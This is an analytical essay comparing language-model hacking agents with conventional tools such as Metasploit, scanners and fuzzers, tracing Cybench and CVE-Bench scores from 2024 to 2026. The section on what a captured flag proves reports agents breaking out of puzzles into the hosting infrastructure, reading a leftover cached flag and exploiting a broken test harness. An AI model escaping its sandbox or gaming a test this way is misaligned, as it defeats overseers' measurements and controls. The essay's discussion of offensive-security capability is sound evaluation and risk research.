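# Language-model agents and conventional hacking tools: which is more dangerous, and how fast that is changing

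## The claim and the tools it compares

People who protect computer systems use much the same software as people who break into them. Both groups look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make a system do what its owner forbids, and use exploits, the code or sequences of actions that turn a vulnerability into a break-in. A penetration tester, unlike a criminal, does this with the owner's permission. For decades their software worked mostly from fixed rules, lists of known flaws, random trial or mathematical solving. Since about 2023, researchers have been building language-model agents, in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, runs commands on a computer and uses the results of each command to choose the next one.

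A research group at Stanford University raised the question of whether its own work had produced something more dangerous than the older tools. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) presented a benchmark of hacking puzzles and an agent to attempt them. They published the code for both and explained why in the paper's ethics statement.

### A prediction and a defence in the same statement

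Zhang and colleagues wrote that the agents of that time posed limited risk because they could not complete difficult security tasks. The agents solved only puzzles that had taken the fastest human team eleven minutes or less. But their capabilities were growing, and agents "may soon substantially outclass non-LM based tools", where LM stands for language model. They would then do harm on a larger scale than existing technology does. Zhang and colleagues added that publishing their framework might make this happen sooner.

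In the same statement, Zhang and colleagues defend publication largely by arguing that their agent resembles existing tools. Metasploit, a library of ready-made attacks, and OWASP Nettacker, an automated scanner, are both open source, so anyone can download them, including criminals. The profession accepts this because, in the statement's words, "the benefits vastly outweigh the risks". Zhang and colleagues put their agent in the same class because it also finds and exploits vulnerabilities. They also argued that other groups had already released similar code, that governments needed evidence about what agents can do, and that restrictions tend to hurt law-abiding users most, since criminals can turn to black markets.

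The prediction and the defence are in tension. The comparison with Metasploit applies an existing judgement about Metasploit to agents, which works only as long as an agent does roughly what Metasploit does. An agent that substantially outclasses Metasploit carries a different risk and a different benefit, since defenders get the stronger tool too, so the old judgement doesn't settle the question either way. The prediction and the defence are compatible if the defence is a judgement only about 2024. The Cybench website comes close to this reading when it gives as a reason for release that testing "did not reveal significant risks". But the group released the software around the model, and anyone can later connect a stronger model to it.

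The verdict on Metasploit itself has thin support. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, knew of no academic research on the ethics of open-source penetration-testing tools, but they did find customs. Testers publish general attack tools freely but usually hold back an exploit for a specific new flaw until the maker has had time to fix it, and sellers of covert remote-control software often check their buyers. Happe and Cito then read the papers behind 15 language-model hacking prototypes, including Cybench. Three of the papers argued that their prototype was not sophisticated enough for real use, though one of those three also reported complete success in five of ten simulated multistage attacks. Happe and Cito still favored publication. They class agents with the general attack tools and would address the agents' greater autonomy by keeping a person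 in the loop.

### What the conventional tools do

A vulnerability scanner tests a running system from the outside by sending it requests and comparing the responses with a catalogue of known kinds of flaw. The operator supplies the addresses and sometimes a login, then uses judgement to sort the results. Sorting can take a lot of work. *Automating Penetration Testing Within an Ambiguous Testing Environment* (2018), a review of web application scanners, noted that they often raise false alarms, especially where the tester cannot see the source code. A scanner also has no model of what an application is for. If a hospital's website shows one patient another patient's file, the scanner may miss the flaw because the page loads normally and matches nothing in the catalogue.

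An exploit framework such as Metasploit is useful once someone knows the flaw. The operator picks an attack from the library, enters the target's address and the settings, and chooses what code to run after the break-in. The framework then delivers the attack. It doesn't help with a flaw that nobody has written an attack for, and when an attack fails, the operator has to work out why.

Static analysers use rules to search a program's code for flaws without running it. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, Arizona State University, 2026) describes several ways of doing this. Taint analysis follows data that an attacker controls as it moves through the program. Other analysers match known bad patterns, or turn the code into a database that the analyst can query. The operator needs good rules and either the code or a reconstruction of it. Static analysis covers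 more behaviour than the program can actually show, so it also warns about flaws that can never occur. Some flaws also leave very little for a rule to match. When a permission check is missing, for example, only someone who knows the application can tell that the code should have included one.

A fuzzer runs the program on large numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. The better fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and alter it further. Before this can start, somebody has to write a harness, a small piece of code that passes the inputs to the part under test, and provide sample inputs or a grammar that describes valid ones. Fuzzers work best with a sanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it misuses memory. Writing harnesses takes manual work and knowledge of the project, so many projects have too few of them, according to Bajaj and colleagues. The fuzzer tests only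 the code that the harnesses reach, and it misses flaws that defeat the program's purpose without crashing it.

Symbolic execution finds inputs by solving equations instead of guessing. Suppose a flaw lies behind a test that lets an input *x* through only if 3*x* + 7 = 3,000,001. A fuzzer that guesses blindly among 32-bit numbers has about one chance in 4.3 billion per try. A symbolic-execution tool records the condition as an equation, passes it to a solver and gets *x* = 999,998. The method is harder to apply to large programs because every branch can double the number of paths, so thirty independent branches already give more than a billion. There are also some conditions that the solver cannot solve. The operator has to confine the analysis to a small region and describe the environment that the code depends on.

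In each case a person supplies most of the understanding by writing rules, harnesses, specifications or detectors. Bajaj and colleagues call this work a persistent bottleneck in automated discovery.

### The agent's loop

Zhang and colleagues define their agent by three operations, which it repeats at every time step *t*:

$$r_t, a_t = \mathrm{Act}(m_t)$$

$$s_t, o_t = \mathrm{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

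$$m_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

The model first receives the memory *m*, a text that holds the task and recent events, and writes a response *r* containing an action *a*. The action is a command line that a person could type at a terminal. The software around the model, called the scaffold, runs the command, which changes the state *s* of the computer and produces an output *o*. The scaffold then adds the response and the output to the memory for the next round. The 2024 scaffold had the model write a reflection on the last output, a plan, a line of thought, a log and an action, and it kept only the opening instructions and the last three rounds in memory. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop more finely, into eight stages from reading the request to criticising the result, though simple agents skip some of them.

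In practice, an agent differs from a scanner because it reads the output of each command before choosing the next. Bajaj and colleagues saw this by accident when they told an agent to examine a closed-source driver through IDA, a program that turns machine code back into something readable, but IDA was not running. An ordinary script would probably have stopped with an error, but the agent used a basic disassembler instead and still found problems.

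Agents also run conventional tools. The Cybench agent worked inside Kali Linux, a Linux version for security testing. On Windows drivers, Bajaj and colleagues had agents read reconstructed code and propose possible flaws. The agents then wrote scripts for angr, a symbolic-execution tool, to check whether any input could reach each flaw. The scripts followed function calls at most three layers deep, to keep the analysis manageable, and ruled out many false proposals. Agents can also write a fuzzer's harnesses and sort its crashes. The phrase "non-LM based tools" obscures the fact that agents use these tools too. Metasploit does nothing without an operator, so the useful comparison is between a person and an agent using the same tool.

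Operators who hand the tools to agents still have to deal with false alarms. Most of the flaws that the agents proposed in Windows drivers were not real, and a person had to sort them. In about 25 web applications, the agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities and had already run a demonstration attack for each one on a local copy. A second round of agents cut the list in half, but the researchers still found many false reports when they checked the rest by hand. One report concerned an automated workflow that could expose cloud passwords, but only a developer who already held the organisation's credentials could start it. The researchers favour the method and are describing their own experience with it. They did not run the conventional tools alone on the same targets for comparison, and they list measuring where agents outperform existing approaches as future work.

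### Four tests of "outclass"

Zhang and colleagues do not define "substantially outclass." Four tests make the phrase more specific, and an agent can pass one while failing another: reach, autonomy, the skill an operator needs, and cost per success.

Reach is the range of flaws and targets a tool can handle. Memory errors in open source code, business-logic mistakes in closed systems and defended company networks each pose different problems. An agent has greater reach than conventional tools if it finds or exploits flaws that those tools miss even when competent people use them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses a similar idea, a "TTP shift" (for tactics, techniques and procedures), meaning that a model significantly alters how attackers work compared with conventional methods. It rates puzzle benchmarks such as Cybench as very valuable for detecting this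 shift. That rating seems too generous unless someone also tries conventional tools on the same puzzles, because the agent's score alone shows only what the agent can do.

Autonomy here means how many decisions a system makes before a person has to step in. Running time is a poor measure of it, because a fuzzer can run for months without anyone watching. Shahriar and colleagues grade systems on four levels. A level 0 system only recommends actions, level 1 assists an operator, level 2 carries out parts of a job but waits for approval at critical points, and level 3 works from start to finish with little or no human intervention. These levels describe the authority that designers give a system, but a system with full authority can still get stuck. When Bajaj and colleagues let an agent plan its own checks on the firmware of a small device, it requested that they buy a specific brand and model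 of Bluetooth sniffer and operate the hardware by hand.

The third test is how much skill the operator needs, so the operator matters more than the software. Metasploit already reduced the skill needed by packaging other people's exploits, though its users still have to know which one fits. An expert's success with an agent is therefore weak evidence of how much skill the agent requires. An informative trial would give some novices an agent and others the conventional tools, then compare their results.

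If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, each success costs *c*/*p* on average, so a $5 attempt that works one time in twenty costs $100 per success. False alarms add to the cost. If checking a report takes an hour and one report in ten is real, each real flaw also takes ten hours of checking. In an often-quoted finding from 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both could do. That figure compares agents with people, not with scanners or fuzzers, which can repeat their work very cheaply once somebody has set them up.

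### Capability and danger

An agent could pass all four tests and do little harm, if few criminals used it or if their victims were well prepared. A simple formula keeps the two matters apart:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × damage per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of it that splits attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. The four tests affect different terms. A lower skill requirement adds attackers, while autonomy and low cost increase the attempts each one makes. Greater reach raises the chance of success or opens up richer targets.

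Murray and colleagues calculate the probability term by treating an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed and multiplying their chances, each conditional on the step before. Suppose four steps each succeed 90% of the time and a fifth succeeds 10% of the time. The whole attack then works about 6.6% of the time. An agent that makes the four easy steps certain to succeed raises this only to 10%, whereas one that lifts the hard step to 50% raises it to about 33%. An agent's effect therefore depends heavily on which step it improves, and a benchmark of single skills does not show which step is the hard one. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark that uses simulated networks, makes the related point that tests of isolated abilities do not fully capture when finding a flaw starts to turn into a realistic compromise.

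Defenders can reduce every term. Taking down infrastructure that attackers depend on reduces the number of attempts. Fixing flaws quickly and dividing a network into isolated sections lowers the chance of success. Good backups limit the damage from ransomware, which locks up a victim's files for money. Defenders can also use agents for some of this work.

Murray and colleagues estimated the terms of the formula for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Their baseline is a world in which attackers have no useful AI, and so in effect have only the conventional tools. They then estimated how each term changes when attackers have an AI system that can solve a given task from Cybench or from BountyBench, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities. In seven of the nine cases, the best AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk, and no single term accounted for most of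 the increase. An increase is plausible, but its size is less certain, and the researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Most of the estimates came from a language model simulating security experts. Nine human experts also judged one of the cases, ransomware against smaller firms, and they expected far larger increases than the model's estimates, in places more than ten times as large.

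*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) makes the fullest case against inferring danger from capability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, both at Cisco, start from ordinary risk assessment, which identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and then estimates the consequences. A benchmark identifies the hazard and covers part of the second step, since attackers are more likely to use something that works. It doesn't measure whether they would bother, which depends on whether the new method saves them money, lets them hit many victims at once, requires less expertise or evades defences. They name Cybench among the benchmarks whose creators treat a solved task as direct evidence of risk.

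Lukošiūtė and Swanda's best example is phishing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and could write fluent fraudulent emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded a sudden fall in phishing after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. Writing the emails was probably never the hard part of phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may simply have been slow to adopt the technology, and figures from 2023 cannot rule that out.

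Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot in the middle of a job, phrased them innocently and gave them to three leading models of 2024. The models answered at least 90% of the questions and got between 33% and 55% right. Despite these scores, Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate, because the help sped up known techniques and was useful mainly to people who already had the knowledge. That judgement cannot simply be applied to agents, because it covers chatbots that answer questions, and they warned that automating the work after a break-in would be more worrying. Their method does apply to agents. Two of their recommendations were to compare models with the tools attackers already have and to report costs, and the 2024 claim needs both kinds of evidence.

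Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the reasonable objection that nobody can reliably predict which capability will become a threat, so evaluators should track all of them and treat a rising score as an early warning. They reply that researchers cannot study everything and have to set priorities. The objection and the reply can both be right, because an early warning is useful even if it doesn't measure the size of the harm. The warning can also come late, since outside groups have reportedly used better scaffolds to draw more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

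Records of real attacks are of limited help in settling the matter. The same report notes growing evidence since January 2025 that attackers use AI, but it cautions that incident records are rarely enough to tell with confidence whether AI or something unrelated caused a trend.

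## Competition puzzles: the limits of 2024 and what became of them

Zhang and colleagues based their conclusion that agents could not do difficult security tasks on Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from capture-the-flag competitions. In these events, teams break into prepared programs and systems to find a secret string, the flag, which they submit for points. They took 17 puzzles from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, 9 from Glacier and 2 from HKCert, all released between 2022 and 2024. They wanted professional-level contests because earlier public collections came from events for high-school and university students.

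Sixteen of the puzzles are about cryptography, eight are about web security, and six are about reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does. The remaining ten cover forensics, attacks on running programs and miscellaneous problems. For each puzzle, the group wrote a script that reproduces a working solution, to make sure that the puzzle could be solved.

Cybench measures a puzzle's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it during the competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This is an improvement on earlier collections, which relied on points that organisers set before anyone played, but some of the times are rough. HackTheBox did not list first solves, so Cybench uses the time of the fastest of the eight teams that finished everything. The 52 minutes given for MOTP, an HKCert puzzle,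 is an estimate based on a chat announcement and a guess about when the organisers released the puzzle.

MOTP also shows how the scoring works. A website asks for a password and three one-time codes. The agent gets a copy of the site's source code, which contains a working username and password and checks the one-time codes so loosely that it accepts the value "true". An agent that notices both mistakes can log in and read the flag. In unguided mode, the agent gets only the description and the files, and scores 1 if it finds the flag and 0 if it doesn't. In subtask mode, it answers five questions in order, beginning with which file holds the credentials and ending with the flag. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, named the wrong file for the faulty comparison but got everything else right, including the flag, so it scored 4/5 for subtask performance and a full point for the guided task. No model solved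 MOTP unguided.

### The eleven-minute limit

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best unguided score in the main 2024 runs, solving seven of the 40 puzzles (17.5%). GPT-4o solved five, and Llama 3 70B, the weakest of the eight models, solved two. Between them, the models solved 73% of the puzzles with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes and none with a longer one.

Hints helped less than one might expect. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of the subtask questions, the most of any model, but captured only 10% of the flags with hints, the same share as without them. It could often complete parts of an attack but not the whole attack.

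Zhang and colleagues concluded that models struggled to make the "insights" that take experts time to find. Their example is Robust CBC, the puzzle that took people almost 25 hours. A solver has to see that pairs of truncated messages can be combined and use this in a length extension attack, which makes a valid check value for a longer message without the secret key. Even when the hints included the length extension idea, no model could carry out the attack.

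### How much of the limit lay in the setup

Besides its three-round memory, the agent in the main runs had only 15 steps and a single attempt. At each step, most models could read 6,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and write 2,000. A team that spends a day on a puzzle can run hundreds of commands and keep notes on all of them.

One of the published logs weakens the group's own example. In an unguided attempt at Robust CBC, the agent first had to connect to the server that ran the puzzle. It searched far too wide a range of network addresses, hit a two-minute timeout, and tried other ways of finding the machine. After thirteen commands it still hadn't reached the server, so this run didn't test whether it had the insight to solve the cryptography.

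Zhang and colleagues also tried a continuous terminal, which let the agent interrupt a running command. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped the slow search, checked ten addresses and connected. When it had three attempts per puzzle, the terminal raised its guided score from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the hardest puzzle it solved in guided runs went from a 52-minute one to one of 2 hours and 3 minutes. But GPT-4o did worse with the terminal. In one run it left out the newline that submits a command and needed eight more tries to notice, which used up much of its fifteen steps.

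None of these variations got any model past 11 minutes without hints, which supports the group's diagnosis. But they kept the same limits on steps and tokens, so they tested only part of the setup.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, loosened more of these limits in a joint test of OpenAI's o1. For the Cybench part, the American institute allowed 100 messages per attempt and gave the model a record of all its earlier steps. It also added a Python interpreter and a decompiler for reading machine code, and fixed bugs in some of the puzzles. o1 solved 35% of the puzzles on an average single attempt, and the best of the comparison models, all released between June and October 2024, solved 30%. Both scores are well above the 17.5% of a few months earlier. Some of the gain may come from newer models or repaired puzzles, but I would be surprised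 if the longer runs contributed nothing. Results on NYU CTF Bench, a separate set of puzzles, suggest the same. An agent system that divided the work among three agents scored 19.0% there, against 13.5% for an earlier system. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) attributes that gain to the way the system split up the context.

The institute's repeated attempts give some support to the other side. If each attempt on a puzzle succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, known as pass@*k*, is

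$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With ten attempts at each of the 40 puzzles, o1 solved 18 (45%) and failed the other 22 every time. Trying again rarely helped. If o1 had had a 35% chance of success on every attempt at every puzzle, it would have solved nearly 99% of them. It may have lacked the insight needed for the 22 it failed, or 100 messages may still have been too few.

In later tests on its own puzzles, UK AISI gives models up to 2.5 million tokens per run, about twenty times what the 2024 agent could have used in 15 full steps. UK AISI has reported that raising such caps changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. The 17.5% is best read as a lower bound on what the models of 2024 could do. It is unclear how much higher they could have scored, and nothing suggests that a bigger budget alone would have let them solve Robust CBC.

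### From 17.5% to a full score

Agents passed this limit within about eighteen months. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks tests of dangerous capabilities, lists a score of 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later scores come from Anthropic's own tests, as summarised in *Section 3*, a set of third-party notes on the company's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic released that model only to selected defenders.

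| Model | Model released | Cybench score | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 17.5% | 40 puzzles, one attempt, 15 steps | Zhang and colleagues |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | 40 puzzles, average single attempt, 100 messages | US AISI and UK AISI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% | leaderboard entry | TakeOverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 89% | 35 puzzles, average single attempt | *Section 3* |
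| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 96% | same | *Section 3* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% | same | *Section 3* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | same | *Section 3* |

These figures aren't directly comparable. The rise from 55% to 89% in two months compares results from different testers, who probably used different setups. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 puzzles because of infrastructure problems, so a perfect score there shows only that the model could solve at least 87.5% of the full set. Even so, the eleven-minute limit clearly no longer holds. First solve times rise fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so roughly thirty puzzles should be above 11 minutes. Even if all five omitted puzzles were among those, the model must have solved about two dozen of them.

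Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to AI World, Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies it, that Cybench was "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". AI World gives the Opus 4.6 score as about 100% with thirty attempts allowed per puzzle, which is a much weaker result than the single-attempt average in the table. In both accounts, Mythos Preview reached 100% on single attempts.

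The models probably did get better at what Zhang and colleagues had found missing, or at something close to it. In Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), the testers described Claude Opus 4 as markedly better at changing its approach after a failure, where earlier models had persisted. The security company Irregular tested the models on a separate set of 48 challenges and reported in *From Scripts to Strategy* that Opus 4 solved 31 and the smaller Sonnet 4 solved 25.

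OpenAI's best-known figures come from another set of puzzles, which it selected from public competitions and graded itself, and they can't be compared directly with Cybench scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports a rise from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the scoring as pass@12, the chance of at least one success in twelve tries, estimated from sixteen runs per puzzle. A puzzle that the model solves one time in ten scores about 72%, so 76% does not mean that the model usually succeeds on the first try.

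Much of that rise seems to come from memory. When the new model's working memory fills up, it can compress its record of the work and continue, and OpenAI let it do so across as many as ten stretches. The company names this ability to stay on a long task as one of the main causes of the improvement. Irregular tested the same model on its own challenges without making full use of the feature, and found it similar to GPT-5 or slightly worse. It solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 and 1. The two tests used different tasks, so they don't prove that memory caused the difference, but the results are consistent with that explanation. They also suggest that the three-exchange memory of 2024 held agents back.

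UK AISI has an even harder suite of 95 puzzles, and it built the advanced ones with security firms. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the tasks at the practitioner level and 71.4% at the expert level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

A full score also depends on how much the tester spends. In August 2026, six months after Anthropic had declared Cybench saturated, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of the strongest models then available on Cybench and three other puzzle collections, stopping each attempt once it had cost $3. The median model recovered 36% of the Cybench flags. Three of the six models came from Chinese developers, and all six ran in D-CIPHER, a scaffold built for capture-the-flag puzzles, with its default settings. Anthropic used different models and a different setup, so the cap may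 not be the only reason for the gap. Still, current agents can score far below 100% on a tight budget. Even at a 36% success rate, an attacker spending up to $3 per attempt would pay at most about $8 per flag on average.

### What a captured flag proves

A correct flag doesn't prove that the agent carried out the attack the puzzle was meant to test. Early in Zhang and colleagues' work on Cybench, an agent got into the puzzle's server through the software that hosted both the server and the agent's own machine. In another case, the agent found a flag that the setup process had left in a cache. They fixed both flaws after reading the runs by hand. OpenAI accidentally gave o1-preview a broken puzzle, and the model got the flag through a flaw in the test infrastructure. Such shortcuts show some skill, arguably the kind that matters in a real attack, but they make the score hard to interpret.

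Milner and colleagues tried to measure how common the problem is by having two language models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, read the record of every run and label each step to find the first point where the agent exploited the target. They counted a flag as a demonstrated exploit if it appeared after that point. On Cybench, a median of 62% of the recovered flags met this test, the lowest share among the four collections. With a 36% recovery rate, this means that a little over a fifth of attempts produced a demonstrated exploit.

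That is probably somewhat harsh. The judges had no reference solutions, and some puzzles have no clear moment of attack. A command that lists the readable text in a program, for example, may be sound analysis or may just turn up a flag that someone left exposed. Across all four collections, 127 flags appeared first in a model's reasoning, and human reviewers decided that the model had properly worked out 115 of them. Security researchers also re-judged a sample of 92 runs, and their agreement with the automatic labels was 93.5% on genuine solves and 86.7% on undemonstrated ones.

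Contamination is another concern, because competitors publish their solutions, models train on text from the internet, and a model that has seen a solution may repeat it. This hardly mattered for the 2024 results. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all successful runs were on puzzles published after the model's training data ended, though they couldn't settle the question for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But every later model could have learned from the original write-ups and from Cybench itself, which the group published with solutions and logs of its runs.

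Older puzzle sets show how large the effect might be. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which Claude 3 beat the median human score on a university competition from 2022, then scored zero on the 2023 edition, which came after its training data ended. Milner and colleagues cite CTFusion, a 2026 test that used live competitions. Agents solved 14.4% of the puzzles in the reused NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% of the live ones, though the live puzzles may just have been harder. Stronger evidence comes from web search, which raised one agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%. Several of the flags that agent submitted came from published solutions.

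However, reviewers in the 2026 audit found only nine cases, among 1,056 recovered flags, where a model had recalled the flag from memory. The audit would not catch a model that remembers the method from a write-up and uses it, because the run would look the same as one where the model worked out the method itself. I think this form of contamination is more likely for Cybench, so it is unclear how much of the climb to 100% reflects skill that would carry over to a new problem.

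Even when an agent solves a puzzle honestly, its task is easier than a real attacker's. Each Cybench puzzle is guaranteed to contain a flaw that someone has already exploited, and the agent receives the server's address and, often, the source code. OpenAI notes in its system card that competition puzzles test isolated skills on pre-scripted attack paths, not whether a model can plan and run a whole operation in messy real systems. The company judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored 76%, remained below its "High" threshold for cyber capability. To test longer operations, developers and governments now use cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks.

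### The comparison that nobody ran

Zhang and colleagues predicted that agents might outperform tools that use no language model, but they did not test any such tool on their 40 puzzles. Their evidence covered how far agents had got and how quickly models were improving.

Running Metasploit or a scanner on Cybench would have revealed little. Sixteen of the puzzles are cryptographic, and neither tool is built to find a mistake in a newly invented cipher scheme. A near-zero score would mostly show that the puzzles were written for people. The reverse-engineering puzzles would allow a fairer comparison, since a symbolic-execution tool can solve some puzzles of this kind once an expert has written a short script for it. But writing that script is a good part of the work, and the agent in Cybench could have written it too.

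The closest thing to a baseline for conventional tools in Cybench is the first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve a puzzle, because the teams were free to use those tools. This baseline is demanding because it uses only the fastest team's time, and 4,493 teams entered the HackTheBox event alone. People had already solved every puzzle in the set, so even a perfect score would show only that an agent had matched what competitors could do with ordinary tools, not that it could do more.

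## Head-to-head trials against scanners, exploit frameworks and code analysers

A few groups have run agents and conventional tools on the same targets, and their results conflict. In April 2024 a GPT-4 agent beat a web scanner and Metasploit by 87% to 0%. In August 2025 a scanner found about twenty times as many flaws as an agent did. In two trials against code analysers, from December 2025 and June 2026, the language model did better in one and worse in the other. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and found that researchers assess security agents in "often incomparable" ways, with different datasets, baselines and measures. They also found that papers use the word "agent" for quite different systems, which matters for one of the trials here.

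### Thirteen flaws out of fifteen

A one-day vulnerability is a publicly disclosed flaw that some owners haven't yet fixed. Attackers can read the description and try to work out an attack before they do. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 such flaws in open-source software, including WordPress plugins, container management software and Python packages. Fourteen came from the public CVE list. The other was a database timing flaw described in an academic paper. Attackers had used a form of it against a cryptocurrency exchange, causing $50 million in damages.

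Fang and colleagues' agent was 91 lines of code around GPT-4, with a terminal, a browser, web search, a file editor and a code interpreter. The researchers gave it the CVE description of each flaw and five attempts, and judged by hand whether an attack had worked. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once, and 40% of single attempts succeeded. GPT-3.5, eight open-source models, the web application scanner ZAP and Metasploit exploited none. Without the CVE descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one flaw (7%).

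Fifteen flaws is a small sample. For *x* successes in *n* trials, with *p̂* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95% Wilson interval for the agent's success rate, based on 13 of 15 flaws exploited, is about 62% to 96%. For ZAP and Metasploit, which exploited 0 of 15, it is zero to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²) = 3.84/18.84, or about 20%. The second interval is too narrow because Fang and colleagues could not run these tools on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages. If the tools ran on only ten, the upper limit rises to about 28%. Luck still can't explain the gap, but the agent and the tools were doing different jobs.

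ZAP cannot use a description written in English, and Metasploit needs an operator to pick the attack. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that neither tool exploits flaws autonomously, and call both "strictly weaker" than their agent for that reason. They are right about autonomy, but the trial did not compare the agent with a person who had the same descriptions and the usual tools, which would have been fairer.

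The runs without descriptions are a fairer comparison, since ZAP had no description either. In those runs, the GPT-4 agent exploited one of the 15 vulnerabilities and ZAP exploited none. The confidence interval for the agent's success rate is about 1% to 30%, so the difference could easily be chance. The agent identified the right vulnerability in a third of the cases but exploited only one of them.

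Critics also objected that working exploits for many of the 15 flaws were already public. The agent had web search, so it could have looked for them. Fang and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 might have memorised the answers, and found that it still exploited 9 of the 11 flaws that came after its training data ended. This doesn't settle the objection, because a web search also returns pages newer than the training data. The researchers withheld the agent's prompt for ethical reasons, which makes the trial harder to repeat. If the agent did find and adapt public exploits, it was automating what a low-skilled attacker does. That would be evidence that agents reduce the skill an operator needs, and weaker evidence that they reach flaws other tools can't.

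An average agent run cost $3.52, or $8.80 per successful exploit at a 40% success rate. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour of work at $50 an hour. The half hour may be too short. When some of the same researchers later built a larger test, they spent 5 to 24 hours per flaw setting up the vulnerable application and reproducing the exploit. At the same hourly rate, that is $250 to $1,200, though an attacker would not have to set up the application. Fang and colleagues did not compare the agent's cost with that of a ZAP scan, which is close to free.

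Later summaries of the trial tend to omit these conditions. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) does mention that the agent had CVE descriptions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats the result of 87% against 0% without mentioning the descriptions. It also calls the two scanners commercial, though both are open source, and describes the shift from earlier automated methods as "qualitative".

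### Forty critical flaws

The larger test, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), gave a much lower score. Fang and two of his co-authors from the 2024 trial also worked on it. The team collected web-application flaws published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 with a severity of at least 9 out of 10, and kept the 40 it could reproduce in open-source software. A program monitors each application and reports success if the agent achieves any of eight outcomes, such as reading protected files, altering the database or logging in as administrator. In the one-day setting the agent gets the official description of the flaw, and in the zero-day setting it gets only the application's address and the goals.

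With descriptions and five attempts, the agent from Cybench solved one of the 40 tasks (2.5%). Teams of agents did better once they had sqlmap, a conventional tool for attacking databases, and solved up to five (13%). The 95% interval for five of 40 is roughly 5% to 26%, well below the 62% to 96% of the earlier trial. The fifteen flaws in that 2024 trial were probably easier, and people judging by hand may have been more generous than an automatic grader. Whatever the reason, the trial's 87% success rate doesn't apply to one-day flaws in general.

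Scores have risen a good deal since then. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four Chinese models on version 2.1 of the benchmark, and Kimi-K2.5 did best.

| System | One-day | Zero-day | Attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench agent, 2025 | 2.5% | – | 5 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Agent team with sqlmap, 2025 | up to 13% | – | 5 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Cybench agent with Kimi-K2.5 | 30% | 22.5% | 4 | Fan and colleagues |
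| Agent team with Kimi-K2.5 | 37.5% | 35% | 4 | Fan and colleagues |
| CyberEvolver with Kimi-K2.5 | 45% | 37.5% | up to 16 | Fan and colleagues |

The Cybench agent's score rose from 2.5% to 30% with a newer model and one fewer attempt. The newer model probably accounts for most of the increase, though some of it may come from differences between the two versions of the benchmark.

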